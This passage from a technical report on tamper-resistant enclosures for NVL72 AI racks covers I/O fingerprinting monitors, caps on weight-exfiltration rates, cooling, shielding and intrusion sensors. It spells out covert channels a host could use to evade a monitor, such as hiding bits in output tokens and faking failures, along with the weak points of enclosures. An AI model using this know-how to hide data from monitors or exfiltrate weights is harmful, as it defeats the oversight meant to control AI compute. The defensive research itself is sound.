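Vera Rubin's network cards may already have a suitable control system in BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA is introducing to help providers manage and secure the machines. Astra runs on the rack's BlueField-4 cards, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes it as a single control point for setting up, isolating and operating large AI systems. But NVIDIA built it for the operator, so an inspector who distrusts the operator would need an independent way to check it.

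Wherever it sits on the network, a monitor at the wall can measure how much data each rack exchanges and with which partners. It can recognise the steady exchange of updates in a training run that spans many racks. It can also limit the run's size by sharing keys with no more than a fixed number of partners. It doesn't detect NVLink traffic. If a job fits into one rack, only its inputs and results cross the wall, so the monitor provides little information about the 72 accelerators' work in between.

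To learn more, the monitor needs measurements from inside the seal. Petrie and Aarne suggest copying parts of the accelerator's memory or reading power use, which is hard to falsify without modifying the hardware. They point out that an NVL72 tray has eight drive slots, some of which may be empty, and that a separate guarantee processor could plug into one. An owner might forge memory readings that pass through several components, but a rack seal makes this harder because it encloses all of them.

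### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to monitor a data centre without a chip that both sides trust. All traffic in and out would have to pass through a device placed where the data centre connects to the outside world.

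The device computes a hash of the data in each group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and that nobody can turn back into the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and asks for the matching data. The host sends that data to a separate facility, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the declared job to see whether it gives the same output. If enough samples pass, the inspector can conclude that the declared work took up all of the cluster's time.

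A host could still hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover, such as unused fields in packet headers or the gaps between packets. The device therefore overwrites the unused fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To keep either side from choosing the random numbers, each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

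Passive optical splitters send each side a copy of the light in the fibre, so neither has to trust the other's electronics. The host can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the host hasn't altered them. This avoids the need for a processor that rival states would both accept, which is one of flexHEG's harder problems.

Storage at the edge of a data centre is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, with 200 bytes of data per token. That comes to 40 gigabytes per second, or 1,260 petabytes per year. They estimate that storing a year of this data would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, which they consider an upper bound. This is under 1% of the cost of the data centre.

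Copying all the traffic at the wall of each rack would take too much storage. One GB200 rack can send 3.6 terabytes per second to the cluster, 90 times the outside traffic of those 100,000 accelerators. A copy would take 311 petabytes a day, so a single busy rack would fill the storage needed for a year of that outside traffic in about four days. The device therefore belongs at the site's outer connection, or perhaps at the outer connection of a group of racks, an option Cankaya and colleagues also consider.

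The proposal depends on data having no other way out, and it leaves ensuring this to others. Rack seals solve part of that problem by stopping the host from adding a radio or a spare cable inside a cabinet. Somebody still has to watch the cables between the cabinets and the device.

The main gap is in the model's output. When the facility reruns a job, tiny rounding differences can change some tokens, so the inspector has to tolerate some mismatch. A host that controls all the outputs can hide about 0.1 bits in each token within that tolerance. With 200,000 accelerators, the total is 40 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. At the example site, with the same output per accelerator, it would be 2 megabits per second, and a terabyte would take 46 days. Methods that make the output exactly repeatable could shrink this channel, and DeepSeek has released software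 for that purpose. The other hidden channels are much smaller. By faking hardware failures at a believable rate, a host could send only about 1,000 bits per day.

The device also barely restricts traffic into the data centre and, like any monitor at the edge, can't detect work whose results never leave. Nobody has built one yet. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that runs at 39 megabits per second, and they expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The parts exist, but nobody has tested whether they work together against a determined government.

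### Why a sealed rack still needs a rate limit

A seal does not stop a thief who controls the software on the rack and sends the weights out through its legitimate ports. The 72 cluster ports together carry 3.6 terabytes per second, so they could move a one-terabyte model in 0.28 seconds. Encryption doesn't help if the thief also controls the machine at the other end. A log of hashes would reveal the theft only afterwards.

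Thiergart and colleagues therefore require a hardware cap on outgoing data rates that software cannot lift. Their draft applies the cap to a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network containing the machines that handle protected weights. It doesn't set a maximum rate or specify whether to isolate a rack, a room or a building.

The cap follows from the size of the model and the time a theft should take:

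cap = model size ÷ theft time

Suppose the operator wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least 100 days, so that staff have time to notice it. The cap on outbound data is then 10¹² bytes ÷ 8.64 million seconds, or about 116 kilobytes per second. This is just under one megabit per second, so a single one-gigabit-per-second management uplink would be about a thousand times too fast.

The limit of 116 kilobytes per second has to apply to the whole site. If every rack held a copy of the model and could send data at that rate, a thief could take a different part from each of the 139 racks and have the whole model in 17 hours. Split equally, the site's limit allows each rack only about 830 bytes per second.

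Training could not work with such a cap on the cluster ports, because the racks need to exchange terabytes every second. The cap should instead apply to the links that lead out of the group of racks. Inside the group, the cluster ports can run at full speed if the seal, the switches and the keys ensure that only other sealed racks can read the traffic. Stored copies of the model should also be readable only by the sealed racks, using keys that never leave them.

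The main drawback of the cap is that it limits how much output users can receive. If each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens per second, the example site could produce 20 million tokens per second. A token takes about 18 bits even without packaging, so the output would be 45 megabytes per second, almost 400 times the cap. If the operator raised the cap to allow all of this output, a thief could take the terabyte in about six hours. The 100-day cap allows about 51,000 tokens per second, the output of 26 accelerators.

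A laboratory that uses a model mainly for its own research could work within this cap, but a company that serves the public from the same racks could not. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach only works if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. They suggest keeping the output small, for example by leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning or by doing more processing inside the enclave. Anything above the cap would have to leave on encrypted disks, and they warn that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

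### When the links inside are already encrypted

Nvidia's newer racks encrypt the spine, which protects it without a seal. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a "unified security domain" that covers all 72 accelerators, the 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat's claim that the rack encrypts "every bus" goes further than Nvidia's wording.

With NVIDIA's confidential computing, the model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the key into protected memory only after the hardware passes attestation. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed with this protection on. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that turning it on in a Blackwell server reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. The test covered more than link encryption and was not run on a full rack, but it suggests that lost speed alone is a weak reason to leave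 the spine unencrypted.

The example site can't use any of this because its GB200 racks use Nvidia's Grace CPU, and Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) likewise requires an Intel or AMD processor with the right security features. The spine of a GB200 rack therefore depends on the enclosure for protection.

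The most plausible reading of Nvidia's position on newer racks is that it defends the wires against physical attack but makes no promise about the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encrypting the PCIe link guards against physical attacks on the link itself, so Nvidia does consider an attacker who probes the wires. But Thiergart and colleagues, citing Nvidia's documents, say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and Petrie and Aarne found in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated physical tampering.

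NVIDIA doesn't mention physical attack in its description of the Vera Rubin version. It does offer a configuration called Confidential Bare Metal, which it says keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. Because the provider can open the rack, a customer might read this as a promise of protection against physical attack, which is more than NVIDIA's documents support.

Attestation doesn't fill the gap either, because it can't show whether somebody has soldered a probe to the board beside a genuine chip. Attesting a rack is also harder than attesting a chip, since a Vera Rubin rack has 108 processors to check, plus the switches. In the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme, Nvidia's speakers listed attesting all of them as one trusted system among the challenges.

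Encryption is also a poor fit for a treaty because it keeps a customer's data from the operator or a thief, whereas an inspector wants to constrain the customer and the operator. Petrie and Aarne note that confidential computing makes it harder to falsify a record of what ran, but doesn't stop a developer from running something else without any checks. Preventing that requires a guarantee processor, which needs an enclosure whether or not the links are encrypted.

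In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on all links, such as NVLink, between accelerators that handle protected models, and tamper protection wherever the data is unencrypted. The unencrypted areas include the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, because the chips have to decrypt the data to work on it. Even with encrypted links, a seal still protects the chips, the voltage regulators that an attacker could use to disturb them, and the management controllers.

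Whether to encrypt the spine inside a sealed rack depends on the adversary. In treaty inspection, the host gains little by reading its own data, so a seal that reveals any added hardware is enough. To protect model weights, it is worth slowing the rack by a few per cent to encrypt the spine, because a thief who gets inside the enclosure for a few minutes would have to attack a chip, which is much harder than clipping a probe onto a cable.

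## Enclosing the rack while coolant, air and power pass through

A GB200 NVL72 turns about 120 kW of electricity into heat, all of which has to cross the tamper boundary. A plain steel enclosure with 9.5 square metres of surface, and air inside 15 degrees warmer than the room, would lose only about 1.4 kW through its walls. The rest has to leave through openings, and the designer has to stop anyone from getting in through them.

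### How coolant moves through the rack

Most of the heat leaves the rack in liquid coolant. NVIDIA describes a loop of coolant that picks up heat from the chips and passes it to the building's water. The two liquids never mix, but exchange heat in a coolant distribution unit, a box of pumps and thin metal plates that can stand at the end of a row or inside the rack.

From the distribution unit, the coolant takes this route:

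1. A hose about 2.5 cm wide carries it to the supply manifold at the back of the rack. Lenovo, which sells the GB300 version, offers manifolds that connect at the top or at the bottom.
2. It enters each tray through a blind-mate connector, which has a valve that closes when a technician pulls the tray out.
3. Inside the tray, it flows through cold plates, metal blocks with fine channels that sit on the accelerators and CPUs.
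4. It leaves through another connector, enters the return manifold and goes back to the distribution unit.

The 18 compute trays and nine switch trays each have two coolant connectors, so a rack has 54 joints where coolant can leak. Only two pipes need to pass through the enclosure wall. Lenovo's manifold also has a bleed valve at the top to let out trapped air. Staff must either finish bleeding the loop before they seal the rack or have a third opening to reach the valve.

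### What still needs moving air

The NVL72 is partly air-cooled. According to NVIDIA, fans cool the network cards and storage drives in each compute tray, and the power supplies are air-cooled too. Server maker QCT (2025) says a GB200 rack sends 115 kW of heat to liquid and 17 kW to air. Air therefore removes about 13% of the 132 kW total, which is the most that half of the rack's power shelves can deliver. At a 120 kW load, the same share is 15.5 kW. Lenovo puts the GB300's share at about 10%, which is lower partly because that version has cold plates on its cluster network adapters.

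Two formulas turn these figures into flows:

air (m³ per second) = heat in kW ÷ (1.2 × temperature rise)

water (litres per minute) = 14.35 × heat in kW ÷ temperature rise

The table assumes that the air warms by 15 degrees and passes through the vents at 2.5 metres per second, a moderate speed for server equipment.

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Total heat | 120 kW | 135 kW |
| Heat into air | 15.5 kW | 13.5 kW |
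| Airflow | 0.86 m³/s | 0.75 m³/s |
| Open vent area, front | 0.34 m² | 0.30 m² |
| Share of the rack's 1.34 m² front | 26% | 22% |
| Heat into liquid | 104.5 kW | 121.5 kW |
| Water flow at a 10-degree rise | 150 L/min | 174 L/min |
| Water flow at a 20-degree rise | 75 L/min | 87 L/min |

The back of the rack needs at least as much open area as the front. If air had to remove all 120 kW of heat, the vents would need 2.7 square metres, twice the area of the front face, so enclosing this much computing requires liquid cooling.

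Lenovo lists the coolant flow a GB300 rack needs at different supply temperatures. At 25°C, the rack needs 59 litres per minute, and the pressure drops by 2.3 psi (pounds per square inch) across it. These figures rise to 89 litres and 4.9 psi at 35°C, 119 litres and 8.5 psi at 40°C, and 177 litres and 18.4 psi at 45°C, the warmest supply allowed. If liquid takes 90% of the heat, the coolant leaves at about 55°C in each case. A litre of warmer coolant absorbs less heat before reaching that temperature, so the pumps have to push more coolant through. A wall design that warms the supply by even a few degrees therefore makes the pumps work much harder.

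### Taking coolant through the wall

A 2.5 cm coolant opening leads only to the inside of a stainless-steel manifold, and then to connectors and cold plates with passages too narrow for most tools. To reach the electronics, an attacker would have to cut outwards through the metal from inside a pressurised pipe. Draining the pipe first would force the rack to shut down. The coolant pipes are probably the least useful opening in the wall for an attacker, so the designer should spend less on protecting them than on the vents.

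Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to protect them. One is to run the pipes through the boundary with a barrier inside that lets liquid through. The barrier reduces the coolant's pressure, and the loss grows with the coolant's speed. At 150 litres per minute, water moves through a 2.5 cm pipe at almost 5 metres per second, and a plate with half its area open would reduce the pressure by roughly 7 psi. This is nearly as much as Lenovo's whole rack loses at 40°C, and the return pipe needs a plate too. Widening the pipe to 5 cm at the plate cuts the speed to a quarter and the loss to about 0.4 psi. Dirt can clog the plate, so it needs a filter upstream, outside the wall, where staff can change it.

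The other option is a closed loop that stays inside the enclosure and transfers its heat through a liquid-to-liquid exchanger at the wall, so no coolant from outside flows past the chips. If the exchanger is added to an existing distribution unit rather than replacing it, the heat has to cross one more set of plates, which might leave the inner coolant 5 degrees warmer than the supply outside. On Lenovo's figures, a rack with a 40°C supply would then run at 45°C and need 49% more flow and more than twice the pressure. A site whose supply is already above 40°C could not add the exchanger this way.

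Moving the existing coolant distribution unit inside the wall avoids the temperature penalty, because the heat crosses the same number of plates as before. Supermicro's *SuperServer srs-gb200-nvl72* includes an optional in-rack unit that can remove 250 kW and has two pumps that technicians can swap while it runs. The rack has space for it, since the trays, power shelves and management switches fill only 37 of its 48 units of height. But pumps wear out, and the example site would have 278 of them behind seals. Supermicro also sells a 1.3-megawatt unit that stands in the row. Twelve of those could serve all 139 racks, and technicians could service them without opening a rack.

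For treaty inspection, a barrier in each pipe with the distribution units outside seems enough, because the host would have to work slowly and conspicuously to get anything useful out of the pipe. A closed inner loop makes more sense where the owner is the adversary and faces no inspectors. An owner who controls the coolant can also chill or overheat the chips to provoke errors, and the loop only slows this down. Petrie and Aarne list temperature and its rate of change among the measurements that sensors inside the boundary should take.

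An inspector can also measure how much heat the rack gives off, using a flow meter and two thermometers on the pipes outside the wall. The heat output shows roughly how heavily the rack is being used, without access to the inside.

### Letting air in and keeping tools out

The vents are a bigger problem. Plain holes would let someone push a wire or needle probe straight through the front vents to the trays' network ports, USB sockets and drive bays, or through the back vents to the NVLink spine.

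The usual vent in a shielded cabinet is a metal honeycomb, a panel of narrow parallel tubes. It blocks radio waves that are much longer than the tubes are wide, while air passes almost freely. But the tubes are straight, so, like plain holes, they leave a line of sight into the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using metal foam instead, because its passages wind. Radio sensors could also detect drilling by measuring the foam's particular shape.

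Foam resists airflow more than honeycomb does. A 2.5 cm layer of coarse aluminium foam would cause a pressure drop of roughly 65 pascals at 2.5 metres per second. Pushing 0.86 cubic metres of air per second through one layer at the front and another at the back would take about 110 watts, under a thousandth of the rack's power. The GB300's trays each have eight fans that spin at up to 34,000 revolutions per minute, which can probably manage this. Spreading the foam over the whole front face would cut the air's speed to 0.64 metres per second and the resistance by a factor of between 4 and 15. The main drawback is dust. The manual for a shielded cabinet from Enconnex calls for regular cleaning, and foam's winding passages clog more easily than honeycomb's straight ones. The designer should put a replaceable dust filter outside the boundary, so that staff can change it without touching the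 seal.

The enclosure could also have no vents, with fans circulating the same air past a water-cooled coil. The coil needs only about 22 litres of water per minute, but the water must be colder than the air, which Lenovo says may not enter the trays above 35°C. Water at 40°C or 45°C is fine for the cold plates but too warm for the coil, so many sites would need a separate chilled supply and two more pipes through the wall. Returning the air from the back of the rack to the front at 5 metres per second would also take ducts with a total width of about 8 cm over the full height of the cabinet.

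| Design | Temperature | Pressure | Space | New failure points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in each coolant pipe | No change | 7 psi, or 0.4 psi in a widened pipe | A wider piece of pipe | Clogging |
| Distribution unit inside the wall | No change | Little change | Some of the 11 free rack units | Two pumps and their power supplies |
| Extra exchanger at the wall | About 5 degrees warmer | 18.4 psi instead of 8.5 psi, at a 40°C supply | Exchanger and pumps | A further set of pumps |
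| Metal foam over the vents | Slightly warmer air | About 65 pascals per layer | A few centimetres of door depth | Dust |
| Air circulating past a cold coil | Needs water well below 35°C | Extra fans | Coil, and 8 cm of ducts | Fans, condensation, two more pipes |

### Shielded racks and security containers

Some manufacturers already sell closed cabinets for sensitive electronics. They come from two traditions, one concerned with radio signals and the other with burglars.

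Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal the data it handles. The US government calls this problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. The shielded racks that Thiergart and colleagues ask for have to meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification for radio shielding. It is usually read as requiring 100 decibels of attenuation at most frequencies up to 10 GHz, which lets out one ten-billionth of the signal's power.

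Products vary around that level. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) offers up to 80 decibels of shielding in a cabinet 40 rack units high, with filters on the power lines and panels for fibre. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* reaches up to 100 decibels at 10 GHz and holds 42 units. Spectrum Control guarantees 60 decibels up to 1 GHz for the standard cabinets in *EMSEC Cabinets*, and offers 100 decibels up to 18 GHz on request. None of these is tall enough for the NVL72, which needs 48 units, but ETS-Lindgren also builds custom-size enclosures to NSA 94-106.

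Heat is the larger obstacle. Used-Line, a reseller of second-hand equipment, lists a shielded cabinet by Raymond EMC with filtered ventilation for loads of up to 36,000 BTU. If this means BTU per hour, as is normal for cooling equipment, the limit is 10.5 kW. That is less than a tenth of an NVL72's heat, but the coolant pipes carry away all but 15.5 kW, so vents about one and a half times as large would be enough. Shielded cabinets with coolant pipes also exist. According to ETS-Lindgren's data sheet (2026), the Red Edge enclosure has hardened filters or shielded feed-throughs on all its power, data and cooling openings, and provides at least 80 decibels of shielding up to 10 GHz.

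Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 level of shielding or a reduced one. Reducing it from the full 100 decibels to 60 lets out 10,000 times as much power, so an eavesdropper could pick up the same signal from 100 times as far away. Some buyers already compromise. A purchase specification on BidNet Direct, a site for public tenders, calls for a cabinet that meets NSA 94-106 but lists its performance as up to 60 decibels at 10 GHz. A lower level for the rack seems reasonable if the room is also shielded, as the draft standard already requires, because the signal has to get through both layers.

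These products' ratings end at 10 or 18 GHz, but the signals in the spine extend to about 50 GHz because each pair of wires carries 200 gigabits per second at two bits per symbol. Honeycomb with tubes 3 mm wide also stops blocking radio waves at roughly 50 GHz. It is unclear whether anyone could recover useful data from 5,184 cables transmitting at once, but a designer who wants to protect model weights should measure the leakage at 50 GHz before relying on a certificate that stops at 10 GHz.

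Shielding also helps treaty inspection by blocking signals from any radio hidden in the rack before it was sealed. Without shielding, an inspector would have to search every tray to find one.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) approves burglar-resistant containers for classified material. Its *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* (2004) covers steel cabinets built to hold working computer equipment. Class 5 generally means ten minutes' resistance to forced entry. The draft SL5 standard has two guard response times, five and fifteen minutes, and ten minutes' resistance is long enough only for the first.

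*Tempest Information Processing Security Container* (2026), a product sheet, describes a design that combines the two traditions. A shielded enclosure rolls out of a safe on a track, its cables plug into a removable panel, and a heat exchanger is fitted at the factory. Buyers in severe climates can add an air conditioner on top of the safe. The layout is a good model for a sealed NVL72, but the product is meant for a few pieces of office or network equipment. An air conditioner that size would be far too small to cool even the air-cooled part of the rack.

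### Bringing in the power

Lenovo's version of the rack has one 60-amp cable for each power shelf, which confirms that eight shelves have eight feeds. Buyers can also choose six shelves, which reduces the number of holes for power cables to six. But if three of the six shelves lose their supply, the other three can deliver only 99 kW, less than the GB300 rack's 135 kW.

Each power feed needs a fixed socket in the wall, so that an electrician can replace the outside cable without disturbing the seal. In a shielded enclosure, each feed also needs a filter that passes the mains frequency and blocks higher frequencies, which could carry data out along the wire. The Raymond EMC cabinet takes up to six 30-amp feeds at up to 240 volts, about 43 kW in total, so an NVL72 would need filters with a higher power rating. Filters don't hide slow changes in the rack's power draw, so an outsider with access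 to the cables could still tell when a training run starts or stops. This would reveal information about a laboratory's work, but it would also help an inspector.

For most sites, it is better to keep the power shelves inside the wall and bring power in through eight filtered cables. The shelves are 96 to 98% efficient, so moving them outside would remove 3 to 4 kW of heat from the enclosure at full load, around a quarter of all the heat that has to leave by air. But 120 kW at 50 volts is 2,400 amperes, and Norton gives the rating of the rack's bus bar as 1,400. The bar can carry this load because shelves at the top and bottom feed it from both ends, so no part of it carries much more than half of the current. Shelves outside the wall would also have to feed both ends, which would require two large insulated openings in place of eight small ones.

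### Leaks, fires and emergency access

Leak sensors matter more in a sealed rack, because a drip that a technician might see in an open row goes unnoticed until the water reaches something electrical. Lenovo's parts list includes a tray under the rack to catch leaks and detection modules that report over the management network. A 5 cm deep tray covering the whole cabinet floor holds about 32 litres. If a pipe breaks completely while a shared distribution unit keeps pumping at 150 litres per minute, the tray overflows in about 13 seconds. The sensors should therefore automatically close a valve outside the wall. A closed inner loop can spill no more than it contains, which is perhaps its best practical advantage. Falling pressure in that loop would also show that somebody had cut a pipe.

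A leak is also a security problem because it gives the host an excuse to open the cabinet, and a host that wanted a few hours inside could cause one. Inspectors should treat every leak as a possible break-in and keep the sensor's record. In a tamper-responsive enclosure, the designer must also ensure that coolant splashing on the wall's sensors does not trigger the response.

Fire is easier to handle in a vented rack than in a closed one. Smoke leaves through the vents, where the room's detectors can pick it up, and if the room has a gas fire-suppression system, the trays' fans draw the gas in. A closed rack that recirculates its air needs its own smoke detector and its own gas nozzle, with another pipe through the wall. Thiergart and colleagues require every utility opening in a secure room, including those for fire suppression, to keep the perimeter intact, and they list fire suppression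 and cooling systems shared between secure areas among their unresolved questions. The GSA specification covers only cabinets without insulation, so even an approved container would not necessarily protect its contents from a fire in the room.

Some tamper responses are fire hazards. Petrie and Aarne mention nanothermite, a reactive material that could burn out a chip when a sensor triggers it. It may be acceptable on one chip, but few insurers would want it on 72 chips in a closed cabinet. A large capacitor that destroys the chip with a voltage surge looks safer, but it stays charged after the mains power is cut, so it needs a label to warn firefighters.

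Emergency access is simpler for a rack than for a locked room because nobody can be trapped inside a rack. Staff can cut the power at the panel and the coolant at the valves without opening anything. They could also do little inside in time. If the coolant stops while the chips keep running, even 50 litres of still water in the rack would warm by half a degree per second, so the rack has to shut itself down within a minute. Firefighters may still have to force the door. If the seal is tamper-evident, the rack then needs an inspection and a new seal, but a tamper-responsive seal might ruin the whole rack. If firefighters could switch the response off, an attacker could do the same by faking a fire.

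### Which racks can take a wall

The GB200 and GB300 NVL72 are good candidates for a retrofit. Their dimensions are standard, the coolant already arrives through two pipes, and the air needs about a quarter of the front face. The rack's extension frame leaves space for foam and bent cables without changes to the trays. The main difficulty is width, because racks stand side by side in rows. A skin that adds 5 cm to each rack would lengthen the example site's rows by 7 metres in total. A site that is already full would have to drain and disconnect racks to make room, so it makes sense to fit the enclosure when the rack arrives, or even at the factory.

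Older air-cooled racks are harder to enclose. A cabinet with four eight-accelerator servers gives off about 40 kW of heat, all into the air. It needs 2.2 cubic metres of air per second and 0.9 square metres of vent, which is two-thirds of the front. Foam over that much of the door would work, but it would leave little solid wall to protect, and the network cables would also have to pass through what remains. Sealing the servers individually or locking the room is probably more practical.

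Vera Rubin racks may be easier to enclose than any rack now installed. Manish AI, a personal blog, describes them as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans or hoses in the trays, a liquid-cooled bus bar, and a load of 187 to 227 kW. If this is right, the enclosure would not need air vents, which are its largest openings, and a designer could close the front completely except for the cables. The coolant pipes would have to be larger, though. Removing 227 kW with a 10-degree temperature rise takes about 326 litres of water per minute, which would flow through a 2.5 cm pipe at about 11 metres per second, far too fast for durable plumbing. An enclosure built around the GB200's pipes and vents would therefore need new walls for Vera Rubin, even if the cabinet were the same size.

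## Detecting an intrusion anywhere in the cabinet

A steel wall slows down an intruder but doesn't raise an alarm, so the enclosure also needs sensors, or marks that an inspector can check later. These have to cover the whole cabinet, which for a GB200 NVL72 without its extension frame means about 1.4 cubic metres of volume and 8.7 square metres of surface.

Most experience with sensing intrusion comes from hardware security modules, which are much smaller than a rack. One on an expansion card might measure 17 by 11 by 2 cm. The rack has about 180 times the surface area and 3,800 times the volume of such a card. Its edges, where one panel meets the next, total 15.6 m, compared with 1.2 m for the card.

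The cabinet's surface area determines how much sensing material the maker needs and how many places an attacker can choose from. Its volume matters for sensors that monitor the space inside. Apart from the vents and pipes, the edges are the most likely weak points, because a cabinet has doors and panels, and any sensor in its walls has to continue across joints that move. A card, by contrast, can be wrapped in one sheet, glued shut and never opened again.

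### Conductive mesh

Highly rated modules usually detect intrusion with a conductive mesh, a fine electrical line that winds back and forth through the wall to cover the whole surface. A circuit inside the enclosure measures the line continuously, running on a battery when mains power is off. Petrie and Aarne describe one version that measures the line's resistance, which jumps if a drill cuts the line, and another that measures its capacitance (the charge it holds at a given voltage), which changes if part of the line is missing.

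Lines 1 mm apart need a metre of conductor for every 10 square centimetres of wall, which comes to 49 m for the card, 8.7 km for the rack and about 1,200 km for the example site. A 0.3 mm needle could still pass between them. Reducing the spacing to 0.3 mm takes 29 km of line per rack.

A longer line is also harder to monitor. A clean cut is easy to detect at any length, but a shortcut that joins two points without breaking the circuit only lowers the resistance:

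change in resistance = length bypassed ÷ total length

A 10 cm shortcut changes the resistance of an 8.7 km line by about 0.001%. Copper's resistance rises by 0.39% for each degree of warming, so a single degree has about 340 times the effect of the shortcut and would hide it. The designer therefore has to divide the line into short segments. In a 10 m segment, the same shortcut changes the resistance by 1%, and comparing neighbouring segments cancels most of the effect of the warming they share. The card needs about five such segments and the rack about 870, each with its own connection to the monitoring circuit.

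Some makers have put a mesh around an entire computer. Hackaday's *The First Evil Maid Proof Computer* (2016) describes ORWL, a small disc-shaped PC with a monitored mesh around its whole motherboard. HashiCorp's partner listing, *Private Machines*, claims that Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1 was the first server of its kind to earn the level 4 rating. These products suggest that going from a card to a server is feasible. But a server two rack units high has only about 0.9 square metres of surface, roughly a tenth of the rack's, and a certificate doesn't include the share of attacks the sensors catch.

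Servicing is another problem. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) object in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that a mesh cannot be opened and resealed. They were promoting a rival method, but the objection is fair for a module wrapped in a single sheet. On a rack, each door and panel could have its own mesh, with connectors at the joints, though an attacker would study those connectors first.

The newest work on AI hardware is hard to judge. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 work by Happel for tamper-proof accelerator enclosures, but the reference is to the website of TamperSec, a company, not to a published experiment. The company's hiring notice, by Jonathan H, mentions sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests a mesh. It also claims that the product prevents modifications of a few nanometres at the chips. The notice describes what the company wants to sell, and outsiders would need to test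 a finished enclosure before a treaty or a laboratory relied on it. Even if the technique works at the size of a chip, it may not be able to cover 8.7 square metres.

### Enclosures that generate a key

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues developed a cover for circuit boards that derives a secret key from its own walls, partly because such covers don't need a battery. When the device starts, a circuit measures many small capacitances inside the cover, which vary between covers because of manufacturing differences. The circuit corrects small errors in the readings and turns them into the key needed to decrypt the device's data.

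Staat and colleagues doubt that such covers extend easily to a whole system. A rack makes two of the difficulties worse. Its walls are warmer at the back than at the front, and the difference changes with the load, so the circuit has to correct larger errors. A server might also start only a few times a year, so if the circuit checks the wall only at start-up, somebody who breaks in the day after has months before the key fails. The circuit would have to repeat the measurement while the rack runs, as a monitored mesh does.

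The key also has to protect something the owner needs. Petrie and Aarne suggest the accelerator's firmware, but point out that an owner who obtains one working copy, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, can use it to unlock every device. The method is therefore weak for supplier control and better suited to treaty inspection, where the loss of a key used to sign statements is itself evidence of tampering.

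### Measuring the interior with radio

A radio sensor monitors the space inside a metal case rather than its walls. One antenna sends a signal, which bounces off everything in the case, and another receives the sum of the echoes. An object that enters the case changes some of the signal's paths and so changes the strength of the received signal at certain frequencies.

Staat and colleagues call this an anti-tamper radio. It measures 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz and compares each with a reference from when the case was intact:

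d = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²)

In this formula, a is the strength now and b is the strength in the reference. The value of d is 0 if they are equal, 0.2 if one is twice the other, and almost 1 if they are very different. The score is the average of d over all frequencies, and a score above a set threshold raises the alarm.

In the first tests, a robot simulated attacks by lowering medical needles through holes in the lid of an empty aluminium box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 cm. A 0.3 mm needle barely changed the radio measurements until it was about 10 mm deep, because the radio field is weak close to a metal wall. A 0.1 mm needle was reliably detectable at a depth of 16 mm. Radio-absorbing plastic in the box reduced the detection margin, but a 0.3 mm needle 45 mm deep was still detectable at every hole.

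The second target was a running Dell server, two rack units high. The robot could insert needles at 170 positions, but the antennas covered only part of the case well, so the main test used the 117 holes in that part. The test ran for ten days with a 1 mm needle inserted 40 mm deep, while the processors cycled between idle and full load about every three hours and their temperature swung by more than 20 degrees. Before the test, the system took 300 readings under random loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

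With the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, depending on the time. Radio chips that cost less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108. These are good results for a server with its fans on, but the researchers chose the threshold to fit the test readings, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. Protecting the rest of the case would require more antennas.

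Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype had been tested only with metal probes. Staat and colleagues acknowledge this and leave other materials, which disturb radio waves less, to future work. They also drilled the holes in advance, which probably made detection harder, since drilling during an attack would itself disturb the signal.

### How much one fan matters

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, repeated the experiment on a desktop PC case with 250 holes, inserting a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep. With the full 7 GHz of bandwidth, the system detected every insertion. But a signal that wide can conflict with radio regulations, so they tried a band of only 20 MHz. At one typical frequency, the system then missed 77% of the insertions.

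To improve on this, they added a panel with 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two ways of reflecting the signal. Changing the settings changes the pattern of echoes in the case. The most useful test for a rack involved an ordinary cooling fan:

| Reflector settings | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
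| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

With a single fan running, the untuned system was useless because it either raised constant false alarms or missed three-quarters of the needles. Tuning the reflectors to settings in which the fan barely affected the signal restored performance to about the level with the fan off, at which the system still missed a fifth of the needles.

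Shielding could help a rack detect intrusions. If the walls keep the signal in, there is less reason to restrict it to a narrow band, and the wide band detected every needle in the PC.

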